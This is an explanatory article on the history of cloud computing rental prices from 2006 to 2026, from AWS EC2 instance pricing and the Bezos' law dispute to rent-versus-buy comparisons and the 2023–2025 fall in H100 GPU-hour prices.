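# The price of renting AI computing power in the cloud, 2006 to 2026

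## How computing time is rented, and what it cost from 2006 to 2017

Cloud computing companies own data centers and rent out their computers over the internet, charging for the time used, so a start-up or a university laboratory can run a large job without buying hardware. In August 2006 Amazon opened a service called Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) at 10 cents an hour. Companies that train and run AI systems now rent graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) in much the same way, with prices quoted per GPU-hour, meaning the use of one chip for one hour. A GPU-hour costs far more than 10 cents, but the ways of paying for it, and the difficulty of agreeing on whether it has become cheaper, date from the rental of ordinary processors.

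### What a customer rents, and how the customer pays

A customer normally rents a virtual machine, or "instance", which is software that behaves like a separate computer, with a set share of a physical machine's processors, memory, disk and network connection. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, offered only one model at first. Its first announcement, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, described it as equivalent to a machine with a 1.7 GHz Intel Xeon processor, 1.75 GB of memory, 160 GB of disk and 250 megabits a second of network bandwidth. Twenty years later there were more than 1,200 models, according to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026), so there is no longer a single price for an hour. Instances for AI work often hold eight GPUs, and an eight-GPU machine at $40 an hour costs $5 per GPU-hour.

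The largest general cloud companies, mainly AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, specialize in renting out AI chips. Neoclouds matter a great deal for prices in the 2020s but hardly at all before 2017, when most of the recorded prices are from AWS.

With any provider, a customer can usually pay in one of three ways. The on-demand price is the posted price for renting without commitment and stopping at any time. The contract price applies when the customer commits to a fixed term. AWS calls these rentals "reserved" and sells them for one or three years. Sochat and Milroy (2025) report in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* that the discount can reach 72%, but that an AWS customer cannot cancel and can only resell the remaining time. The spot price is the lowest, with savings close to 90%, because it is for spare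 capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. AWS customers used to bid for spot instances, but in 2017 AWS replaced the auction with prices that it sets itself, by a method that customers cannot see.

These differences can be larger than several years of price changes. In 2025, Sochat and Milroy found on-demand prices from $55.04 to $92.46 an hour for an AWS machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, against $31.46 for a block of time reserved in advance. Per GPU-hour, that is $6.88 to $11.56 on demand and $3.93 reserved. Two accurate reports of the same chip's price at the same company can therefore differ by a factor of nearly three.

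All of these are list prices, which the provider publishes. Transaction prices are those customers actually agree to pay, and large customers often negotiate theirs in private. Even list prices for the same machine can change by different amounts on the same day. In March 2012, AWS cut the price of its popular m1.small instance by 6% on demand and by 33% for reserved use, according to All Things Distributed's *Driving Compute Cost Down for AWS Customers* (2012), so a series tracking on-demand prices would show only the 6% cut. Some later GPU rental indices try to capture transaction prices, but the early series used published prices, mostly on-demand ones.

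### Three things that "the price fell" can mean

Rented computing can get cheaper in three ways. The simplest is a price cut on an existing instance. Barr (2013) announced one such cut for AWS: the m3.xlarge went from 50 to 45 cents an hour that November, and customers already running one automatically paid less. The second is a newer, faster instance at the same price. The third is a drop in the lowest price per unit of computing, whichever instance offers it.

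In October 2007, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Gets More Muscle* announced an Extra Large instance at $0.80 an hour. It also introduced the EC2 Compute Unit, AWS's own measure of speed, roughly equal to a 1 GHz processor of the time. In May 2008, AWS's *More EC2 Power* announced a "High-CPU" version with more processing power at the same hourly price.

| | Extra Large (October 2007) | High-CPU Extra Large (May 2008) |
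|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Compute units | 8 | 20 |
| Price per compute unit | 10 cents | 4 cents |
| Memory | 15 GB | 7 GB |
| Price per GB of memory | 5.3 cents | 11.4 cents |

Customers who stayed on the old machine paid the same price as before, while those who moved got two and a half times the computing for the same money, a 60% fall in the price of a compute unit. The new machine was worse value for jobs that needed memory more than speed, so "a unit of computing" is harder to define than it looks. The University of Washington's chart *Lowest Possible Price for a 3-year Rental of 1 EC2 Compute Unit* shows similar drops whenever AWS introduced a new type of instance or a new payment plan, even if it cut no existing price.

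None of the early price series is adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by less than 2% a year on average between 2009 and 2016, so real prices fell slightly faster than the published ones.

### AWS prices from 2009 to 2016

*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) contains the most careful long series of prices. It first appeared as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2018), with the same rates of decline. The economists used the Internet Archive's old copies of AWS's web pages to collect the on-demand price of every EC2 configuration each quarter, in three US regions and for both Linux and Windows. They collected 4,079 prices for 55 kinds of virtual machine.

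To hold quality constant they used what economists call a hedonic method, which treats the price of a machine as the sum of what buyers pay for its features. For each pair of neighboring quarters they estimated

$$\ln P_{i,t} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k X_{k,i,t} + \delta D2_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where $P_{i,t}$ is the price of instance $i$ in quarter $t$, the $X$ terms are its characteristics (processor power, memory, disk, operating system, region), and $D2_t$ equals 1 in the later quarter and 0 in the earlier one. The coefficient $\delta$ is then the price change that the characteristics cannot account for. Chaining the 31 estimates together produces the index. Working in pairs of quarters, instead of running one regression over all eight years, allows the value of a gigabyte of memory to change over time. For storage, where a terabyte in 2016 is much the same product as a terabyte in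 2009, Byrne and colleagues simply followed each price tier.

| AWS product | Yearly fall, whole period | To the end of 2013 | 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (from 2009) | 6.9% | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| Databases (from 2010) | 11.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| Storage (from 2009) | 17.3% | 12.1% | 25.1% |

The average annual price declines given for computing are smaller than the underlying index implies. The index falls from 100 in the first quarter of 2009 to 48.72 in the last quarter of 2016, which compounds to about 8.9% a year, not 6.9%. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2016, the compound rate is about 14.5% a year, not 10.5%. The index is probably more reliable than the averages. Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* (2018), which drew on an earlier draft, also used the total decline and put the fall in processing prices at about half.

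A yearly average does not show how unevenly prices moved. Computing prices did not change in about two thirds of the quarters. The index fell by 28% in the first quarter of 2014, stayed flat for seven quarters, and fell by another 13% at the start of 2016.

Byrne and colleagues suspect that competition at least partly explains the change in 2014. They date Microsoft's first posted prices to early 2014 and Google's to late 2014. The Google date looks too late, because Google was already cutting its posted prices in March, when its infrastructure chief, Hölzle, announced 32% off every size of instance in *Google Cloud Platform Live*. AWS followed within days, announcing cuts from April 1 of 10 to 40% on its older computing instances, 30 to 38% on its newer Linux ones, and 51% on average for storage (AWS 2014). This order of events fits the competition explanation well.

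The economists credit the 28% drop to better machines, since AWS replaced most of its range around the start of 2014 with instances that did much more at similar prices. AWS's January announcement, *Announcing New Amazon EC2 M3 Instance Sizes and Lower Prices* (2014), also describes the M3 machines as faster and cheaper than the M1 generation. But the 28% probably also includes the April price cut. In the storage series, the price of the first terabyte falls by 64.7% in the first quarter of 2014, and the drops in this and the other tiers almost exactly match the cuts that AWS dated to April 1. If the first-quarter storage prices already include the April cut, the first-quarter computing prices very likely do too, especially as the index shows no change in the second quarter.

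The series has two limits. AWS does not publish how much of each instance type it rents, so the regressions give rarely rented types the same weight as the most popular ones. The series also covers only on-demand prices. Byrne and colleagues expect that many customers saw prices fall faster for a while, as they gained experience and moved to reserved instances and volume discounts.

### The dispute over Bezos' law

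In 2014 Greg O'Connor, head of the software company AppZero, had already claimed a much steeper fall. His "Bezos' law", named after Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, says that the price of a unit of cloud computing power halves about every three years, or falls about 21% a year. The name plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The evidence was thin because it rested on three prices, which gave only two halvings. O'Connor went through figures on AWS's blog and found average prices of 80 cents in 2008, 41 cents in 2011 and 21 cents in 2014, as reported by Kiernan (2014), in *Forget Moore's Law in cloud. Meet Bezos' Law*. The calculation ran from May 2008 to April 2014, according to Rosenberger (2014), in *What Does Bezos's Law Mean for Your Data Center?*, so it ended in the month AWS's big cuts took effect. If it had ended a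 month earlier, the second fall in price would have looked smaller, perhaps much smaller.

In Google's March 2014 announcement, Hölzle wrote that hardware costs had fallen by 20 to 30% a year over the past five years, while public cloud prices had fallen by just 8% a year. *Bezos' Law* (DSHR's Blog, 2014) cited the 8% figure against O'Connor and added that the costs of chips and disks were about to fall more slowly, so a past rate was no guide to the next decade. O'Connor replied in the comments that the 8% tracked the price of a given machine at Amazon and left out a 65% increase in its computing power. If that increase came within the same five years, the price per unit of computing fell by about 17% a year, slightly less than Bezos' law predicts. O'Connor did not address the slowing of hardware costs.

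The same argument broke out again in January 2018. Kapwing, a start-up that makes an online video editor, had been planning on falling cloud bills and was not getting them. For Kapwing's *Cloud costs aren't actually dropping dramatically*, one of its founders looked up old Google price pages in the Internet Archive and followed a single instance, the n1-standard-8. It cost $0.504 an hour in November 2014, $0.40 in January 2016 and $0.38 in January 2018. Google's storage price had not moved in three years. At DigitalOcean, a smaller provider, $20 a month bought exactly the same machine in 2018 as in 2014. (AI Impacts, a research group, also followed a single instance, at Amazon.)

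Kapwing's comparison is a sound record of what happened to a customer who did not switch, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. The earliest copy Kapwing could find was from November 2014, just after the March cut of 32% and a further 10% cut that Hölzle (2014) announced in October. Undoing those two cuts gives a price of about 82 cents at the start of 2014, which means the price of the same machine fell 54%, to 38 cents, in under four years. The comparison also starts after Google's storage price cut of March 2014, which was roughly 68% for most customers.

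Supernor (2018) replied within weeks in *Why the cost of cloud computing is dropping dramatically*, which compared successive generations of similar AWS machines, from the m1.large of October 2007 to the m5.large of November 2017. Both have two virtual processors and about 8 GB of memory, but AWS rated the first at 4 compute units and the last at 10. Supernor's headline figure, a fall of "58% per year", cannot be right as it stands, because it averages falls over three-year periods. Other prices allow a rough check. The m1.large started at 40 cents. AWS had cut the price of the m3.large to about 14 cents by April 2014, and Supernor found that the m5.large was 39% cheaper than the m3.large, so it cost roughly 9 cents. The price per compute unit therefore fell from 10 cents to about 0.9 cents.

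| Series | What stayed the same | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor, in Kiernan | A unit of computing | 2008 to 2014 | 20% |
| Byrne and colleagues | The features of all AWS instances on sale | 2009 to 2016 | 6.9% (8.9% from the index) |
| Kapwing | One Google instance | November 2014 to January 2018 | 8.5% |
| The same instance, undoing Google's 2014 cuts | One Google instance | March 2014 to January 2018 | 18% |
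| Supernor, recalculated per hour | The size of an AWS machine | 2007 to 2017 | About 14% |
| Supernor, recalculated per compute unit | A unit of computing | 2007 to 2017 | About 21% |

Bezos' law held up fairly well over that decade on O'Connor's measure, at least for a customer who always rented AWS's current model and cared about processor speed. The hedonic index fell much more slowly, probably for two reasons. It counts the old instances, whose prices AWS left flat, as heavily as the new ones. It also gives more weight to memory than to processor speed, and the memory in AWS's "large" machines hardly grew in ten years. In the typical quarter, a machine with 10% more memory was priced about 6% higher, while one with 10% more processor power was priced only about 2% higher.

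Kapwing's and Supernor's accounts can both be right. Google changed its hardware less visibly and kept the same machine name, whereas AWS put its improvements into new models and left the old ones expensive, possibly to push customers off aging equipment. In simple cases, switching to a newer AWS model was easy. Supernor stopped an m3.large, changed its type to m5.large and had it running again in 55 seconds. But older software sometimes lacked drivers for the new hardware, and customers who never switched kept paying the old price.

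## Renting compared with buying, 2015 to 2023

Customers with several years of steady work need to know how renting compares with buying the hardware, but published estimates differ widely. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* put renting at about 50 times the cost of buying, and its *Current FLOPS prices* (2017) put it at 100 to 1,000 times. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put it at about twice. Most of the disagreement arises because the estimates compared different things.

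### AI Impacts' estimates, 2015 to 2018

AI Impacts measured computing power in GFLOPS, or billions of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on numbers with decimals) per second. To compare hourly rental prices with purchase prices, the group assumed that bought hardware lasts three years, or 26,280 hours, and calculated the cost of renting one GFLOPS for that long.

Its example was AWS's c4.8xlarge, then the largest instance designed for processor speed. In April 2015 it cost about $1.17 an hour for a customer who paid for three years in advance. A user of Geekbench, a program that measures how fast computers run, had recorded 97.5 GFLOPS on one. The cost of a GFLOPS for three years was therefore

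$$\frac{1.17 \times 26{,}280}{97.5} \approx 315 \text{ dollars}$$

Buying a GPU and a processor to run it cost $3.22 to $4.17 per GFLOPS, so renting looked about a hundred times more expensive. AI Impacts then adjusted for AWS's high prices, since an informal comparison suggested that other providers charged about half as much, or $160 per GFLOPS. That is still some fifty times the GPU price. Rent also covers things other than hardware, but AI Impacts thought these were unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

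By October 2017 the same instance on the same terms cost $0.621 an hour, or about $167 per GFLOPS over three years. The estimate for bought GPUs had fallen much further, to between $0.03 and $0.30 per GFLOPS. AI Impacts did not believe that GPUs had improved nearly that much in two years and attributed the difference to "error and noise". It concluded that renting cost two to three orders of magnitude more than buying, even if the rented machine was up to twenty times faster than its old Geekbench score indicated.

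The 2017 page also appears to contain an error. It converts its headline range for all GPUs, $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS, to between $1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and $1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per GFLOPS-hour. Dividing by 26,280 hours gives $1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to $1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times as much. The error does not affect the conclusion, because the comparison with cloud prices uses a separate figure, $3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is consistent with the rest of the page.

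In February 2018 Google began renting out its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), at $6.50 an hour for up to 180,000 GFLOPS. Renting one for three years would cost about $171,000, or 95 cents per GFLOPS. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) gives this as 1.05 GFLOPS per dollar and calls it uncompetitive with the cheapest GPUs "or even the cheapest cloud computing". The comparison with cloud computing is hard to reconcile with the group's own figures, in which computing rented from AWS cost more than $150 per GFLOPS a few months earlier. The TPU figure is a maximum speed and the AWS figure a measured one, but that can't plausibly explain a factor of about 170. The price fell mainly because the customer was now renting an AI chip.

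AI Impacts (2017) left cloud prices out of its assessment of the recent trend in hardware prices because it judged that cloud computing was not a competitive way to buy FLOPS and that hardware costs might have little influence on what cloud companies charged. That is reasonable for a study of the cheapest hardware. But the two prices for the c4.8xlarge imply a fall of about 22% a year, while AI Impacts found that GPU prices per GFLOPS were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 13 to 21% a year. In this tiny sample, rental prices were falling at least as fast as hardware prices.

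### Why the gap came out so large

The c4.8xlarge had ordinary processors (CPUs) but no GPU. The 2015 comparison therefore combined the cost of renting instead of buying with the cost of using CPUs instead of GPUs for work that suits GPUs.

AI Impacts also collected prices for bought CPUs, which ranged from $11 to $354 per GFLOPS, with most below $100. The cheapest by this measure was a $175 desktop chip that reached 15.7 GFLOPS on the same Geekbench test as the rented machine.

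| What $315 (AWS) or $160 (a cheaper provider) is compared with | AWS | Cheaper provider |
|---|---|---|
| Bought GPU, $3 | 105 times | 53 times |
| Cheapest bought CPU, $11 | 29 times | 15 times |
| Bought CPU at $100 | 3 times | 1.6 times |
| Most expensive bought CPU, $354 | 0.9 times | 0.5 times |

Even 15 to 29 times is probably too high, because the $11 price covers only the chip. AI Impacts found that a complete server cost 36% more than its processors, and that three years of electricity added about 13%. Including both lowers the range to roughly 10 to 19 times, though the comparison is still with a desktop chip that no cloud company would put in a data center. The 2017 page gives a much lower price for bought CPUs, $0.71 per GFLOPS, but speeds differed by a factor of five between versions of Geekbench, and this price is based on a version that gave high speeds. It therefore cannot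 fairly be compared with a price based on the old score for the rented machine.

Another problem with the 2017 comparison is that it used a measured speed for the AWS instance but theoretical peak speeds for the GPUs. AI Impacts understood those peaks to be anything from slightly optimistic to ten times too high, and allowed for this by widening the GPU range from $0.03 to $0.30. A cleaner test would use peak speeds on both sides and a rented GPU, such as Nvidia's V100, a data-center chip that AWS began renting out in October 2017.

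According to ServeTheHome's *Amazon AWS EC2 P3 Instances with NVIDIA Tesla V100*, renting a machine with eight V100s cost $136,601 for a year paid in advance, and buying a similar server would have cost just under $160,000. Each V100 had a peak of 15,700 GFLOPS at 32-bit precision, the usual format for such comparisons. Three years' rent at that rate comes to $3.26 per GFLOPS and the purchased server to $1.27, against $0.03 for the cheapest GPUs in AI Impacts' list, which was made up largely of gaming cards. Per GFLOPS, renting a V100 for three years therefore cost about 110 times as much as buying the best-value gaming card. Renting rather than buying accounted for a factor of about 2.6, and the higher price of data-center hardware for a factor of about 42. The second factor was much smaller for AI work, because the V100 was about eight times faster at 16-bit arithmetic, which is precise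 enough for most AI training, than at 32-bit.

Other comparisons of similar hardware suggest the same. *A Study of the Fundamental Performance Characteristics of GPUs and CPUs* (2020) lists purchase and on-demand prices for two matching machines, one with a V100 and one without.

| Hardware | Purchase price | Rental price per hour | Three years' rent, as a multiple of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
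| CPU server, 2020 | $2,000 to $5,000 | $0.504 on demand | 2.6 to 6.6 |
| The same server with one V100, 2020 | $10,500 to $13,500 | $3.06 on demand | 6.0 to 7.7 |
| Server with eight V100s, 2017 | $160,000 | $24.48 on demand | 4.0 |
| Server with eight V100s, 2017 | $160,000 | $15.59, one year prepaid | 2.6 |

None of the purchase prices includes power, cooling or staff, so the true multiples are lower. The multiples also hold only for a machine that is busy around the clock. A laboratory that needed a V100 for 1,000 hours would have paid $3,060 to rent one, compared with at least $10,500 to buy one.

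Renting could cost many times as much as buying when the alternative was a cheap graphics card. *GPU-accelerated micromagnetic simulations using cloud computing* (2015) estimated that a researcher who bought a graphics card instead of renting an AWS instance with one Nvidia GPU at $0.65 an hour would recover the cost of the card after about 480 hours of simulations. Three years is about 55 times as long. The estimate counts only the card, not the rest of the computer or its upkeep. AI Impacts' factor of fifty was therefore about right for someone who already had a computer, could use a consumer card and would keep it running for three years, but it was far too high as a measure of cloud companies' markup on their own hardware.

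### Epoch AI's study of training costs

Cottier and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wanted to know what it cost to train the largest AI models. They collected 142 prices for 24 types of AI chip between 2015 and 2023, of which 90 were rental prices and 52 purchase prices, and estimated the cost of each model in two ways. The rental method is simple:

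$$\text{cost} = \text{price per chip-hour} \times \text{chip-hours used}$$

The ownership method charges each training run for the value that the chips lose while it lasts, which is called the amortized cost:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{value of a chip at the start} \times \frac{\text{chip-hours used}}{8{,}760} \times r \ln 10$$

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and $r$ is the rate at which newer chips make old ones obsolete, set at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate a chip loses about 28% of its remaining value each year and keeps 38% of its original value after three years, whereas AI Impacts wrote off the whole price over three years. How long AI chips keep their value is still in dispute, but a rate of 0.10 lowers the estimates by only 15% on average, and 0.18 raises them by only 10%.

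Cottier and colleagues include a chip's share of the server and the network in its value. For Nvidia's A100, the V100's successor, they used a 2020 price of $15,000 and multiplied it by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, for a total of about $30,600. An hour's use of a new A100 therefore costs about $1.13, and an hour a year later costs about 82 cents. Electricity is extra and averages 9% of the total across the models they studied.

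For the rental method, they had to choose among very different prices for the same chip. They asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and often well below the published ones. They used the three-year contract price by default because they judged it closest to what an AI developer would be quoted, even for a shorter commitment.

The choice of method more than doubles the estimated cost of BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022. Its final training run used 1,161,261 A100-hours. Cottier and colleagues put the cost at $1.99 million by the rental method and about $0.8 million by the ownership method (or $900,000 in their comparison with the actual budget). Dividing the first two figures by the hours gives about $1.71 and $0.69 per A100-hour, which can be compared with AWS's prices for the A100 at its launch.

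| Basis | Cost of the training run | Per A100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | $0.8 to 0.9 million | $0.69 to 0.78 |
| Share of BLOOM's actual budget | $1.2 million | $1.03 |
| AWS, three-year contract | $1.68 million | $1.45 |
| Epoch AI, rental | $1.99 million | $1.71 |
| AWS, on demand | $4.76 million | $4.10 |

The AWS prices come from *AWS Enables 4,000-GPU UltraClusters with New P4 A100 Instances*, which lists eight chips at $32.77 an hour on demand and $11.57 an hour on a three-year contract. An estimate of BLOOM's cost at on-demand prices would have been about four times the actual cost.

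The $1.2 million is itself an estimate. BLOOM's €3 million grant covered the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, so Cottier and colleagues assigned it the same share of the money. The resulting figure is closer to the ownership estimate. In their only other check, the rental estimate was closer. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $1.98 million according to its training log, compared with $1.5 million by the rental method and $0.7 million by the ownership method. With only two cases, it is hard to say which method is more accurate.

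Across all the models, the rental method gave costs about twice as high as the ownership method did. Cottier and colleagues expect the rental method to overestimate costs, since the developers of the largest models usually own their hardware or have private agreements with a cloud company. But the ownership method underestimates the cost of providing a GPU-hour, because it leaves out the data center building, staff, maintenance and loan interest, all of which a cloud company has to recover from its customers. The provider's profit is therefore smaller than the twofold difference suggests.

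In the study's best-known results, the cost of training the largest models grew between 2016 and 2023 by a factor of 2.5 a year under the rental method and 2.4 under the ownership method. These rates don't show how rental prices changed. The rental method multiplies the price of a GPU-hour by the number of GPU-hours used, and that number rose sharply as developers trained on more chips for longer. Training costs would have risen steeply even if the price of a GPU-hour had stayed the same.

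Cottier and colleagues' only comment on the prices is a footnote calling the data "sparse and stable over time". They had 90 prices for 24 chips, fewer than four per chip, spread over several providers and nine years, so some of the stability could come from gaps in the data. AWS's published prices do support the claim of stability. *Analysis of Distributed Deep Learning in the Cloud* (2022) lists eight V100s at $24.48 an hour and eight A100s at $32.77, the same prices as at their launches in 2017 and 2020. AWS did not cut the A100's price until 2025. Vantage's *p3.16xlarge*, an undated page of AWS prices, also lists the V100 machine at $24.48 on demand, but its spot price there is only $4.17.

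### Whether rental prices kept pace with chip prices

While AWS's price for a V100 did not change, buyers of new chips got steadily more computing speed per dollar. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs commonly used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but that estimate has a wide margin of error (1.54 to 3.13 years), and Epoch AI considers about 2.5 years more reliable.

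Epoch AI's current estimate shows faster improvement, about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so it also reflects changes in what they buy. Improvement was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Most of the gain came after that, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The older trend compares GPUs at their launch prices, so the fairest rental comparison also uses launch prices. AWS launched its V100, A100 and H100 instances in October 2017, November 2020 and July 2023, each with eight GPUs. Feldman (2017), in *Amazon is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*, and TechRadar's *AWS unveils new Nvidia-powered GPU cloud instances* reported the first two prices at the time. The H100 price is less certain because AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5 Instances Powered by NVIDIA H100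 Tensor Core GPUs* announced the speed without a price. Lyceum (2026), a vendor, gives $98.32, which is consistent with AWS's later prices. AWS announced a 44% cut to the H100 price in *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025), and 56% of $98.32 is within two cents of the $55.04 listed in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026).

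In the table, speeds are peaks for 16-bit arithmetic in TFLOPS (thousands of GFLOPS), and purchase prices are Epoch AI's for a single chip.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS on-demand price per hour, eight GPUs | $24.48 | $32.77 | $98.32 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.06 | $4.10 | $12.29 |
| TFLOPS, eight GPUs | 1,000 | 2,496 | 8,000 |
| Rental price per TFLOPS-hour | 2.45 cents | 1.31 cents | 1.23 cents |
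| Purchase price of one chip | $11,458 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Purchase price per TFLOPS | $92 | $48 | $30 |

The rental price of a unit of computing halved in just under six years. It would have fallen by about 85% if it had followed Epoch AI's trend for machine-learning GPUs, or by about 80% on the slower trend for all GPUs. The purchase prices of these three chips also fell more slowly than either trend, by 67% per TFLOPS.

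Nearly all of the difference between the declines in rental and purchase prices appeared with the H100. From the V100 to the A100, AWS's rental price per TFLOPS-hour fell 46% and the purchase price per TFLOPS fell 48%. From the A100 to the H100, the purchase price fell another 38%, but the rental price fell only 6%. AWS charged three times as much for an H100 as for an A100, although the chip cost only twice as much.

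CoreWeave's prices suggest that this was due more to AWS than to the chip. TechPowerUp reported that CoreWeave charged $4.76 per GPU-hour for an H100 and $2.21 for an A100 with more memory than AWS's, so the H100 cost 33% less per TFLOPS. In tests by the start-up MosaicML on CoreWeave's machines, the H100 trained language models 2.2 to 3.3 times as fast as the A100. At CoreWeave's prices, switching to the H100 saved money in nearly every case. At AWS's on-demand prices, switching would have raised the cost of the same training by 36% with a 2.2-fold speedup and lowered it by 9% with a 3.3-fold speedup.

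## The H100 shortage and the fall in rental prices, 2023 to October 2025

The H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU with 80 GB of memory, was the successor to the A100, and in 2023 nearly every developer of large AI models wanted it. The first ones arrived around March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investors were putting billions of dollars into companies that hoped to build rival models. Nvidia could not deliver fast enough. Cheah's *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 article for the newsletter Latent Space, puts the longest waits at six months or more. Start-ups feared that a competitor with earlier access might train a better model and win the next round of funding.

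According to Cheah, the rental price of an H100 started at about $4.70 per GPU-hour, peaked at more than $8, and was about $2.85 at several providers at the start of 2024. By August 2024, customers willing to bid for a few chips for days or weeks could rent them for $1 to $2 per GPU-hour. In October 2024, seven resale markets offered them for less than $2.

This price path combines different kinds of rental, and prices rose and fell much less for customers who signed contracts. *GPU Cloud Economics Explained* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis in December 2023, reported that the best deals were around $2 and that desperate customers were paying over $3. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts most one-year contracts at $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half of 2023 and at $1.90 to $2.10 by the end of 2024. Cheah reports that providers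 were pushing commitments of three to five years at $4 or more, with at least half the money up front. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis' figures, unless start-ups paid a large premium for earlier access.

### When an owner loses money

Cheah wanted to persuade readers to rent H100s instead of buying them. That conclusion suits his business, since he co-founded Featherless.AI, which runs AI models for customers on rented chips, but his calculation is easy to check. He assumes that an H100 costs $50,000 to install and maintain, not counting electricity and cooling, and that customers rent it for every hour of its five-year life (43,800 hours). He also assumes that the rental price gradually falls to half its starting level.

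A price that falls steadily by half averages 75% of its starting level. An H100 draws roughly a kilowatt, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest of the electricity prices Cheah considers, the break-even starting price $p$ is given by

$$(0.75p - 0.10) \times 43{,}800 = 50{,}000$$

which gives about $1.66, almost exactly Cheah's threshold of $1.65. An owner who starts at that price and breaks even is charging only about 83 cents by the end.

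Cheah's other threshold, $2.85 an hour, looks less reliable. He argues that below it an investor would do better in the stock market, because the chip returns barely more than 10% a year. On the same assumptions, the return is about 26% if the rent comes in year by year. It is close to Cheah's figure only if all the money arrives at the end of the fifth year. A reader commenting on Latent Space also found that some of the spreadsheet's scenarios subtracted the wrong cell instead of the cost of electricity. Cheah admitted the mistake but thought it changed little. He also overstates the boom by saying that owners were earning over $100,000 per GPU per year, since even $8 an hour around the clock comes to about $70,000.

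The $50,000 is probably too high for the hardware. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) priced a cluster of 1,024 H100s at $283,000 to $318,000 per eight-GPU server without storage, or $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU. But Cheah does not seem to count the rent for data center space. Patel and Nishball estimated in 2023 that hosting a server cost $1,871 a month, or 32 cents per GPU-hour. With their figures for both hardware and hosting, the break-even price is $1.50 to $1.64, so the two problems nearly cancel out.

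The assumption of full utilization is harder to defend, and Cheah himself calls it unreasonable. If customers rent the chip 80% of the time, the break-even price rises to just over $2.

Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, misreads the model by treating $1.65 as a level below which rental prices are unlikely to fall much. The threshold matters to someone deciding whether to buy a new H100, but an owner who has already paid for one loses less by renting it out at $1 than by leaving it idle, as long as the rent covers the running costs.

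### What pushed the price down

Cheah attributes the fall to more chips, new cloud companies, customers reselling capacity they no longer needed, and free AI models good enough that fewer companies trained their own.

Growth in supply is the best-supported explanation for the fall in prices. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) attribute the decline during 2024 to rising H100 production, and its continuation late in the year to buyers turning to the newer Blackwell chips. In April 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast H100 rental prices from the number of AI chips installed, their speed, and the full cost of buying and running them. A year later, it put the error at 2 to 3%. The firm graded its own forecast, but the reported accuracy of a model based on supply and cost is still decent evidence for this explanation.

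Blackwell gave customers a reason to switch. In July 2025, a 90-day reservation on AWS cost $7.81 per TFLOPS for the B200, a Blackwell chip, against $9.88 for the H100, according to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up AWS “Blackwell” GPU Systems Against Prior GPUs And Trainiums* (2025). But Blackwell put less pressure on H100 prices than the comparison of costs implied. Patel and colleagues calculated that an H100 would have to rent for 98 cents to compete with a chip in Nvidia's larger GB200 system at $2.20, and prices on one-year contracts never fell close to that.

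Many of the extra chips reached customers through new neoclouds, so these companies are not really a separate cause of the fall in prices. Patel and Nishball explain that so many could enter because an efficient data center was less of an advantage with H100s than with ordinary servers. The hardware for an ordinary server cost about $301 a month and hosting it another $220, while the hardware for an H100 server cost $7,025 a month and hosting only $1,871. A mediocre operator borrowing at 13% interest could still provide an H100 for about $1.53 an hour, all costs included, and rent it out for $2 or more. By March 2025 there were more than 100 providers. Crosley, whose company installs GPU hardware, cites another vendor's figure of over 300 new providers in 2025 alone.

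The resale explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Companies that had signed long contracts in 2023 could recover some of the money by subletting their chips, and since they had already paid, they could undercut other sellers. Cheah's evidence is the resale markets and the emails he was getting from sellers. Short-term prices also fell faster than contract prices, as they should have if resale had a large effect. In SemiAnalysis' price history, on-demand rental cost about 66% more than a one-year contract in the second quarter of 2024 and about 41% more a year later. However, more competition between neoclouds could have had the same effect.

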